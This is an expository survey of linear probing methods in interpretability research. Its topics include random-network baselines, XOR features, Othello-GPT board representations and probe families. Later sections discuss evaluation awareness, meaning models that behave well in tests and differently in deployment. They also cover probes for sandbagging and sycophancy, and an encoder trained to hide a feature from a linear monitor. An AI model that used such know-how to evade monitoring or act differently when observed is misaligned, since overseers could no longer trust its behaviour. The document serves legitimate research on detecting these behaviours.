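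Untrained networks don't always score close to trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way to find features in a model's raw coordinates without training a probe. On randomly initialised versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, the average scores were about 0.60, against 0.80 and 0.76 for the trained models. None of 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75 on these two random models, but 11 did on a randomly initialised Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection.

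The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that try to split activations into a long list of interpretable features, few of which are active at once. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on randomised versions of those models. The usual quality scores were similar in many settings.

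### Random networks do carry information

A random network may seem an odd choice for a system that lacks the property, since decoder-only language models map different inputs to different representations even before training. A probe can read parts of speech from a random BERT because the information is there.

The comparison with a random network can refute the claim that training put the property there or made it easier to read, but not the claim that the property is decodable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about its own part-of-speech tagging result. The layers that failed to beat the null still contain part-of-speech information, much of which was already in the token embeddings and survived the random layers. The quantity of interest is how much the trained network adds.

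A trained encoder that only matches copies of itself with random weights has not collapsed, because the copies also depend on the input. An encoder that scores far below them is more worrying, because training has made the property harder for that probe to read. But the encoder may have discarded that property to represent others.

### Why random features are enough

There is a general reason why random networks do so well, and Kutluozen and colleagues state it as a proposition based on the classical theory of random features. Suppose that a random feature is a function $\psi_\omega(x)$ with randomly drawn parameters $\omega$, such as one unit of an untrained network. A sufficiently smooth property $y_j(x)$ can be written as an average over all possible random features,

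$$y_j(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta_j(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right],$$

for some weighting $\beta_j$. Now draw $d$ features and give the $i$-th one the weight $\beta_j(\omega_i)/d$. The result is a linear probe, and its output is a sample average of the same quantity, so its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. If no feature exceeds $K$ in size and no weighting has a root-mean-square above $R$, then

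$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

features are enough for $k$ properties to be decoded with a total squared error of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Nothing in the argument involves learning. It does require the property to be a smooth enough function of the input, and $R$ grows as the property gets more complicated, so a network of realistic width can still fail on hard properties.

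High accuracy is therefore compatible with two very different representations. In one, the probed properties account for most of the variation. In the other, they are one faint readout among thousands. Kutluozen and colleagues define the first case precisely. Let $\tilde{y}$ be the properties after whitening. A representation $f$ is a *linear world model* of them with residual level $\sigma^2$ if

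$$f(x) = W\tilde{y}(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 \le \sigma^2 \|W\|_F^2,$$

where the residual $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the properties. Since $\|W\|_F^2$ is the variance that the properties contribute, $\sigma^2$ bounds the ratio of everything else to that. A good probe requires only that the properties can be found somewhere in $f$.

### Predicting the representation from the property

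To tell the two cases apart, Kutluozen and colleagues turn the probe around. *Reverse predictivity* is the share of the representation's variance that a linear function of the properties can predict:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|f(x) - W_{\text{rev}}\,y(x) - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\|^2}.$$

Suppose a representation has 1,002 coordinates, each with unit variance. Two properties have one coordinate each, and the other 1,000 coordinates are unrelated to them. An ordinary probe reaches an $R^2$ of 1 for both properties, but the reverse score is 2/1002, or about 0.002.

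Reverse predictivity has a ceiling. A linear function of $r$ independent properties can vary along at most $r$ directions, so it cannot explain more than the $r$ directions of greatest variance do. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the principal directions of $f$, then

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

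Dividing the score by $C_r$ gives the fraction of the attainable share that the properties occupy, which makes it easier to compare encoders with different spectra.

*Spectral concentration* measures whether the properties align with those leading directions. It keeps the top $r$ principal components, rescales each to unit variance, and computes the reverse score on the result. The third diagnostic, transfer, fits an ordinary probe under one condition and tests it under another, such as a different drawing style.

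They first tested these measures in a simulation, where two known quantities were passed through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then a small network. With random weights, the ordinary probe's $R^2$ was already close to 1 at a width of about 100, while reverse predictivity levelled off near 0.2. At a width of 1,024, a network trained to report the two quantities had a reverse predictivity of 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without. The ordinary probe's $R^2$ was 1.000 in both cases. Spectral concentration was less reliable, because in random networks it rose with width, from 0.16 at the smallest width to 0.71 at the largest.

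To test real encoders, they drew cartoon scenes (SVG-World) containing four people and two animals in known positions. They also used celebrity photographs (CelebA) and two standard collections of simple rendered objects (dSprites and 3D Shapes). DINOv3 and CLIP are vision transformers, and ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network. Each table cell gives the result for the pretrained encoder first and for a random initialisation second.

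| Encoder and images | Ordinary $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16, SVG-World | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 |
| CLIP-B/16, SVG-World | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, SVG-World | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 |
| DINOv3-B/16, CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.02 |
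| DINOv3-B/16, dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 | 0.08 / 0.41 |
| DINOv3-B/16, 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.24 |

On SVG-World, pretraining multiplied DINOv3's reverse score by about eight but its ordinary score by only 1.4. The pretrained encoder is still far from a linear world model, since its reverse score of 0.19 means that the probed positions account for only 19% of the variance in its representation. Probes decoded the positions more accurately from larger DINOv3 models, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of the variance in those models' representations.

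The ordinary comparison also depends on the ridge penalty. The random DINOv3 scored 0.66 with a tuned penalty but 0.33 with a fixed one. Random features have 14 to 29 times less total variance than the pretrained ones, so the same penalty constrains their probe far more. This difference accounted for more than half of the apparent benefit of pretraining under the fixed penalty. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the probe separately for the random network.

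Pretrained networks did not always transfer better between two drawing styles than random ones. The average correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.46 for the pretrained DINOv3 and 0.10 for the random one, but for CLIP the pretrained network reached 0.34 and the random one 0.31. The random ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained one, at 0.46 against 0.27.

### High scores without learning

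The dSprites and 3D Shapes rows show why Kutluozen and colleagues call their diagnostics necessary but not sufficient. On both datasets, DINOv3 with random weights scores much better on reverse predictivity than the pretrained model, and dividing by the ceiling doesn't fix this.

The pictures in these collections contain a single object against a plain background, so its position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. An encoder whose output stays close to its input keeps this variation. Raw 3D Shapes pictures, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, have a reverse score of 0.84 without any encoder. DINOv3 with random weights is also close to dimensional collapse on dSprites. Its effective rank, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, is 1.9, compared with 4.4 after pretraining. A representation that varies along very few directions can still score well on reverse predictivity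 if those directions happen to follow the chosen properties.

The scores also depend on how the properties are encoded. On 3D Shapes, the pretrained DINOv3 trails its random version by 0.56 when the encoding represents angles by their sine and cosine and omits categories such as shape, but leads by 0.08 when every property is a plain index. A low score rules out a linear world model of the properties as encoded, but the encoder may still represent them faithfully along a curved surface or in directions with little variance. A high score is informative about training only when compared with the random version's score.

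### The exclusive-or of arbitrary features

So far, random networks have done suspiciously well on probe tests. In one much-discussed case, however, a trained network passed a probe test for no apparent reason, and its scrambled copy failed.

The exclusive-or, or XOR, of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. If a representation stores the two features along separate directions, the four combinations sit at the corners of a square, with the XOR-true cases at opposite corners. No straight line separates these two corners from the other two, so a linear probe can get at most three corners right, which gives 75% accuracy if all four combinations are equally common. Higher accuracy requires the network to have done some nonlinear computation.

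*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post by Samuel Marks, set out to show that language models do not compute the XOR of two features when combining them isn't useful. Marks took true and false statements about which country a city is in, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B classified "Alice XOR not" (whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not") with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, as they did the XORs in every other case Marks tried.

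If this is common, it is a problem for probes in general. Suppose a truth probe is trained on data where an unrelated feature $b$ is always false. On those data "true" and "true XOR $b$" are the same label, so the probe may pick up both directions. When $b$ is true, the labels are opposite, and accuracy would fall to 50% if both directions had equal variance. Probes usually transfer better than that, apparently because the XOR directions have less variance. In Marks's data, the features "not" and "Alice" showed up in the first and third principal components, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

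One possible explanation is that almost any feature can be decoded by chance from a space with 5,120 dimensions. To test this, Marks shuffled the model's weights within each parameter matrix. "Alice" and "not" were still decodable, but their XOR no longer beat 75%. The test was flawed because the dataset was small and balanced, so a word that happened to go with true statements in the training part had to go with false ones in the test part. This pushed some of the shuffled network's scores well below 50%. Marks reran the probes on 10,000 new inputs as a check. Readers who tried to reproduce the main result also got weaker results. One, using a different model and dataset, got no more than 75% for the XOR. Another found that Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only at its last layer and late in the portion of training examined.

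A random network can also produce XORs under some conditions. One reader passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random layers with skip connections. The XOR of two inputs was not decodable when each input appeared once in the vector, but it was when the vector contained many copies of each. Transformers store many features redundantly, though perhaps not to that extent.

Other explanations hold that training produces the XOR as a by-product. The model may compute many useful features that each correlate slightly with some combination of the two, and a probe can add up these signals. Or the two features may interfere, so that the model represents "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, and that difference is enough for a probe to recover the XOR. A shuffled network lacks both mechanisms, so failing to find the XOR there rules out neither. As one commenter objected, a shuffled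 network is a poor test of any theory in which XORs are a by-product of good general-purpose representations.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows such a by-product in a toy network. The network has 100 on-off inputs, three of them on at a time, and learns to compute for every pair whether both are on. The trained first layer uses only two weight values, one positive and one negative, in no discernible pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, by the sign of each input's weight. These classes respond differently enough that a linear readout can combine them into any function of the two inputs, including XOR, though the network was trained only on AND.

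Newgas's simplified response values also show why probes tend to pick up the plain features. Reading off one input takes weights of about 4, 2.7, −4 and −2.7 on the four classes. Reading off the XOR takes weights of 0, 6.7, 6.7 and −13.3, whose sum of squares is almost six times as large. When both features fit the training data, a penalty on the probe's weights will therefore favour the plain one. When ten or more inputs were on at a time, some networks left the first layer at its random starting values and relied on the readout alone.

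## Linear and nonlinear probes for board positions in a game-playing model

Linear probes' difficulty with XORs also explains why researchers changed their minds about Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can flip many times, so the only sure way to work out the colours on the board from the moves is to replay the game.

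*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained the network to predict the next move. Each move is a token standing for a square, and nothing in the training data indicates that there is a board or which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Their nonlinear probe had one hidden layer. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates, in percent, across the network's eight layers.

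| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Trained on 140,000 championship games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. Because the linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

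The first row of the table is evidence against the concern, repeated in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the nonlinear probe computed the board itself. A random network still carries information about earlier moves, but the nonlinear probe did barely better on it than the linear probe. The nonlinear probe's success on the trained networks must therefore have depended on something training produced.

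### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. At the best layer, a linear probe was 99.6% accurate with these labels and 75% accurate with the labels "black" and "white".

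A short calculation shows why. For an occupied square, let $s$ be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let $p$ be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The relative label is then $m = ps$. If both colours are equally common and unrelated to whose turn it is,

$$\mathbb{E}[m s] = \mathbb{E}[p s^2] = \mathbb{E}[p] = 0,$$
$$\mathbb{E}[p s] = \mathbb{E}[p]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = 0.$$

Neither $m$ nor $p$ covaries with the absolute colour $s$, so no weighted sum of the two can predict it. Their product equals $s$, because $pm = p^2 s = s$. A hidden layer can compute this product as $|m + p| - 1$, using two rectified units per square.

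The linear probe could still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours at random to the occupied squares, which made up 47% of the total, would be wrong on half of those, an error rate of 23.5%. Li and colleagues' linear probe had an error rate of 20.4% to 23.1%, so it had learned very little about colour.

The nonlinear probe therefore did some computation of its own, but only one multiplication per square, to convert the network's labels into the researchers' labels. The network had already computed the flips. Labeling pieces as "mine" and "yours" makes sense because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players.

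Both teams checked that the network uses this representation. They altered the activations so that one square changed colour, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Without any edit, the predictions had 2.72 errors per position on average. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the activations by gradient descent through the nonlinear probe, reduced this to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues simply added the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer and got 0.10. But the network probably doesn't rely only on the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board.

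### What later studies found

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed that the relative labels work and found that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer network. It is therefore unclear how much of a probe's score depends on tracking flips. Nanda and colleagues' random-network baseline doesn't help much to settle this, because it scores about 35%, which is worse than always answering "empty".

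Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this directly. He trained predictors on a summary of the moves that includes who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but leaves out all flips. Their accuracy is a floor $F$. Since the moves fully determine the board, the ceiling is 1, and a probe with accuracy $A$ recovers a share

$$U = \frac{A - F}{1 - F}$$

of the available headroom.

| Labels and probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom |
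|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black/white, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine/theirs, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black and white did worse than a predictor with no access to the network. With relative labels, a linear probe could decode nearly all the information that flips add to the board. The nonlinear probe's 45% is a lower bound, because Garg trained it on fewer positions than Li and colleagues used.

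Other replications report similar accuracy and add detail about the form of the representation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports 99.4% for a linear probe. A new probe trained on activations with the first probe's directions removed scored 33%, the chance level for three equally common states. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaces the 192 separate directions (64 squares times three states) with one vector $r_s$ per square, one vector $f_c$ per state and a matrix $B(h)$ that depends linearly on the activations. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is $r_s^\top B(h) f_c$. This is still a linear probe, but the squares share most of its weights. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304.

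Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, distrusted probes, which can pick up spurious correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for linear maps that align one model's representations with another's. The alignment was up to 99% accurate without any matched examples. They consider this much stronger evidence for a board model than the probing results. Alignment avoids having to choose labels, but models that receive the same moves might develop similar representations without tracking flips, so Garg's comparison is more informative about whether models track flips.

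Good decoding also doesn't guarantee that a network treats the board as the state of the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite a finding that the network trained on championship games can predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that leads to the same board. They infer that a network can have near-perfect legal-move prediction and board decoding while it is probably memorising statistics of move sequences. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 9.4% on this network with black and white labels, so the decoding was not near-perfect here, at least with those labels.

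### Two features on one axis

Relabelling made the linear probe work in Othello, but some encodings have no such simple fix. One small text classifier predicts eight yes-or-no features, including whether a text mentions food and whether it mentions a country, each with more than 95% accuracy. Linear probes on a 64-unit hidden layer have an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the features. For "country", the linear probe's AUROC is 0.487, about chance, while a probe with its own hidden layer reaches 0.987.

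The classifier stores both features on one axis. Let $a$ be the projection of the activations onto the direction that the linear probe for food uses. A positive $a$ means that the text mentions food, and a negative $a$ means that it doesn't. If $a$ is close to zero on either side, the text mentions a country. A linear probe can only split the values of $a$ at a single threshold, so it can't separate texts that mention countries, which lie in the middle, from the others, which lie on both sides. The square of $a$ alone predicts "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. The two features are almost exactly independent in the data (all four combinations occur between 365 and 386 times in 1,500 texts), so the classifier is not relying on a correlation between food and countries.

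Training can also be designed to produce such a code. In a variant of the classifier, a linear probe was trained to predict "country" while the encoder received the reverse of the probe's learning signal. The linear probe ended at 0.519 and a nonlinear one at 0.974. A monitor that checks only linear directions would have missed the feature.

### How much computation to leave to the probe

The argument for weak probes is that their success is easier to credit to the representation. For example, a network might read a picture of two numbers and draw their product. A powerful probe on an early layer could recognise the digits and multiply them itself, so it could output the product before the network had computed it. A linear probe on a few features cannot multiply, so if it succeeds at a later layer, the network has probably computed the product. In very wide layers, this inference still needs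 a comparison with a random network. A linear direction is also easy to edit, as Nanda and colleagues showed.

The argument for expressive probes is that weak ones understate how much information a representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues made this argument using a bound on mutual information, and the two networks above provide examples. Results from linear probes wrongly suggested that Othello-GPT barely represented colours and that the text classifier had lost information about countries.

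Researchers learn most from a probe's success when the probe is weak. To learn the most from a failure, they need a strong probe and enough data to train it. When a strong probe does much better than a weak one, as with Othello-GPT, they have reason to look for better labels. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers may project their own preconceptions onto a network, and that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on the choice of feature. For example, a neuron that holds the squared distance between two objects represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly, and squared distance may be the more natural quantity for computing gravity.

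### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the choice of probe from a principle. A language model turns its final representation $h$ into output scores by multiplying it by a matrix $\Lambda$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(\Lambda A^\top)(A^{-\top} h) = \Lambda h,$$

so one can change the coordinates of $h$ and compensate in $\Lambda$ without altering any output. Lee and Kondor prove a converse. If two models give the same scores on all inputs, their final representations span the whole space and their output matrices have full rank, then an invertible linear map relates the representations. If the output layer also has constant terms, the map may include a shift, which makes it affine.

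They argue that a conclusion about a representation shouldn't depend on which of these equivalent coordinate systems the network uses. If a probe in a family reads a property in one system, the family should contain a probe that gives the same scores in any other. They also require the family to be shallow, which they define as its probes forming a linear space of finite dimension. They prove that the only families that meet both requirements, apart from the trivial one containing just zero, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, such as linear probes (degree 1) and quadratic probes (degree 2).

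This fits both of the hidden codes above. The absolute colour of an Othello disc is the product $pm$, and "country" depends on $a^2$, so both have degree 2. In the text classifier, a quadratic probe on eight principal components reached an AUROC of 0.973. In Lee and Kondor's test on an XOR in 64 dimensions, the linear probe scored 50.1% and the quadratic probe scored 100%.

A full quadratic probe on Othello-GPT's 512 coordinates, however, would need 131,841 coefficients per output. Lee and Kondor therefore also used products of two linear readouts, a form that is preserved under a linear change of coordinates. They tested these on whether a subject and verb agree in number, using scores from linear probes on three Pythia models. The product probe had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for a linear probe and 0.82 to 0.87 for a full quadratic probe, which overfitted.

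The theorem excludes probes with one hidden layer of fixed width only because its definition of shallow requires the sum of two probes to stay in the family, and the sum of two such probes may need twice as many hidden units. The family is still closed under affine changes of coordinates, because the first layer can absorb the change. Linear probes with a penalty on their weights meet the theorem's conditions as a family, but the fitted probe can still change with the coordinates, as the effect of standardisation on the ridge probe showed earlier. The theorem also doesn't determine which degree to use. Lee and Kondor note that the symmetry is exact only at the final layer, whereas probes decode the Othello board best a few layers earlier.

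### A ladder of decoders

Another approach is to use probes of increasing size and see which conclusions change. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for convolutional image networks, whose layers apply the same filters to one small patch of their input at a time. For each layer, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the patch from the layer's output, which requires no human labels, and called the decoder's held-out $R^2$ the layer's recoverability.

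The main decoder is linear. Three larger decoders each add a hidden layer with 1, 4 or 16 times as many units as the probed layer has output channels. They start training from the linear solution. A control fits the same decoders to shuffled patches.

Measured with the linear decoder, recoverability in layers with filters larger than one pixel started close to 1.0 and ended at 0.1 to 0.4 in seven of nine ImageNet networks. The number of directions in which input patches varied, relative to the number of output channels, best predicted recoverability across networks. Training often made the input harder to recover. Averaged over layers, recoverability was lower with pretrained weights than with random ones in 10 of 13 networks, with differences from −0.103 to +0.039.

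Spiridonov and colleagues tested the decoders on 60 combinations of layer and encoder against two criteria they had set in advance. The first required at least 80% of the cases to improve by less than 0.01 between the two largest decoders, but only 63% did. The second required at least 90% to have an $R^2$ below 0.1 on shuffled patches, but only 58% did. The second failure is puzzling because, as with labels shuffled token by token, memorising doesn't help on new examples, so held-out $R^2$ should be about zero or negative. A positive value may mean that the variance in the denominator includes fixed differences between coordinates, which a constant prediction can capture.

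The comparison between pretrained and random weights was more stable. Its sign was the same for the linear and largest decoders in 18 of 20 cases, and the median change was 0.010. But different decoders can produce the same ranking of two encoders even when that ranking is wrong about which keeps more information. Spiridonov and colleagues checked this on 3×3 black-and-white patches, with noise added to the encoder's output, where they could calculate the information exactly. When they compared encoders trained on a classification task with random ones, the more informative encoder ranked higher in 68% of pairs with the linear decoder, 77% with a larger decoder, and 90% with the best possible decoder.

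## Test-or-deployment probes that read the format of the prompt

A linear probe may succeed by reading a property other than the one it is labeled with. This matters for claims about evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or helping a real user. A model with this ability could behave well in safety tests and differently elsewhere. Asking the model whether a prompt is a test hints at the answer, so researchers have looked for the distinction in its activations instead.

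In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) probed Llama-3.3-70B. They subtracted its average activation in deployment contexts from its average in testing contexts, then scored new prompts by their projection onto the difference. On a standard set of 400 test and deployment prompts, their chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random probe, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned a meaningful feature of evaluation. But they noticed that the prompts it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it could classify users' maths questions as tests if they resembled benchmark problems.

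### Crossing context with format

Benchmark questions usually follow a template, such as a question with four lettered options, while requests to chatbots usually don't. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied a prompt's format separately from whether it came from a test or from deployment. The test prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. The free-form test prompts were the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. The free-form deployment prompts were first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had a language model rewrite suitable ShareGPT requests as benchmark questions.

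The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. To stop a probe from using length, Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and drew an equal number of ShareGPT messages for each bin, giving 1,076 prompts of each kind. Some of the rewritten requests also contained answers added by the rewriting model. Removing these answers raised the share of rewritten requests that the probe classified as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the answers had been hiding the effect of format.

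The standard probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B. It was trained only on benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages. The paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Prompts | Format | Label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
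|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | Benchmark | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Rewritten ShareGPT | Benchmark | Deployment | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MuTual openings | Free-form | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ShareGPT | Free-form | Deployment | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The standard probe's output matched the prompt's format in every row. Rewriting the ShareGPT messages in a formal academic tone, without a template, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

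Devbunova claims that probes trained in the standard way fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it. The study covers only linear probes on one model, and some of the prompts are rough proxies. The paired probe's success is also hard to interpret. Both sets of deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and both sets of test prompts came from elsewhere. The held-out examples were split between the same sources, so the probe could have learned to recognise the topics people bring to ChatGPT.

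The labels are debatable too. A multiple-choice question looks like a test even if it started out as a user's request, while the first line of a MuTual dialogue gives little sign of being from a test. A model that could recognize tests might give the same answers as the standard probe.

The models' explicit judgements show the same pattern. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), open models classified Devbunova's prompts with a best AUROC of 0.622. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491. Both were right on more than 90% of the real benchmark questions and on almost none of the rewritten requests. In another experiment, probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own judgements below chance. Those probes therefore probably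 did not depend on exact wording, but they could have used the topic, which can survive rewriting.

### What random directions can rule out

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, report an evaluation direction in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each model's best layer, the direction separated real user messages from prompts in the honesty benchmark MASK with an AUROC above 0.7. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

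Random directions would do just as badly if the two sets of prompts differed only in format. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1 - A$, and a random direction is as likely as its reverse, so the average is 0.5 for any two sets of prompts. Individual random directions also stay close to 0.5 when there are many dimensions. Suppose that format shifts the activations by four standard deviations along one direction, and that the noise is equal in all 5,120 dimensions. A probe along that direction has an AUROC of

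$$\Phi\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.998,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{5120} \approx 0.014$ with it, which shrinks the shift to 0.056 standard deviations and the AUROC to 0.516. Real activations have unequal variances, so random directions vary more than this, but a pure format detector would still beat them easily.

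The matched pairs are a better safeguard because they make the direction less likely to encode format. But Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their test prompts differ in topic, style and length, and a direction only partly aligned with those differences could separate the prompts. In some layers of the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5. In the middle layers of the Nemotron model, it was about 0.3 with scores averaged over tokens. There, the direction that indicated a test on two other benchmarks indicated deployment on MASK, which should not happen if it represented being tested in general.

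The framing of the pairs also matters. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting deployment and wrapped them around identical tasks. Probe directions from the same framing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different framings. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framing.

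Noël also used a stricter control than random directions. It keeps the prompts and the method but randomly flips which member of each pair is labeled the test, so the resulting direction carries no information about evaluation. The direction can still capture large sources of variation because it is computed from real differences between activations. Scored by their greatest distance from 0.5 across all layers, these directions reached 70% to 116% of the values in an earlier study.

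### Comparing the probe with the text

Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone to separate the test and deployment prompts in Nguyen and colleagues' set of 400, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words like "choice" indicated a test, and words like "write" indicated a user's request. Nguyen and colleagues' baselines, which used length and special characters, were therefore far too weak, and these prompts can't distinguish evaluation awareness from sensitivity to wording. The result doesn't show that their probe reads words, because the classifier was trained on the labelled prompts and the probe was not.

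A fair text-only baseline uses the same labels, training examples and test examples as the probe. It might use word counts, short word sequences or sentence embeddings from a separate model. Test examples are most informative when the obvious words point to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran this comparison for probes that predict what capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 94% accurate and the best text baseline 86%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe scored 60% and the baselines 36% to 39%, so the probe's advantage grew from 8 to 22 points.

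The network computes its activations from the text, so if a probe beats a text baseline, that shows only that the property is easier to extract from the activations than from simple features of the wording.

The advantage of probes over word-based baselines may also depend on the test set. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests clearly outperformed a word-based baseline on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent test set, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

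Researchers can also remove text that reveals the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) examines probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out revealing text, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. On models trained to show a behaviour without verbalising it, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. A probe that only detects an instruction to sandbag adds little to reading the prompt. The low scores on the trained models are weak evidence that these models don't represent the behaviour internally, because they may represent it differently from a model following a prompt.

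A steep drop can have other causes. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing highly predictive words took the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe could still separate the two classes using the remaining text, but ranked them backwards.

### The strongest surface classifier as a reference

A natural next step is to subtract the baseline's accuracy from the probe's. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried this on probes for benchmark contamination, which try to detect whether a model saw certain test questions during training. If the suspect questions and the comparison questions differ in style, a probe can separate them even if the model saw neither set. Braun therefore fits the same kind of probe to token embeddings averaged over the prompt, character sequences, simple counts such as length, and the likelihoods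 that an unrelated model assigns to the text. The excess at layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}_{\text{surface}},$$

where BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two sets.

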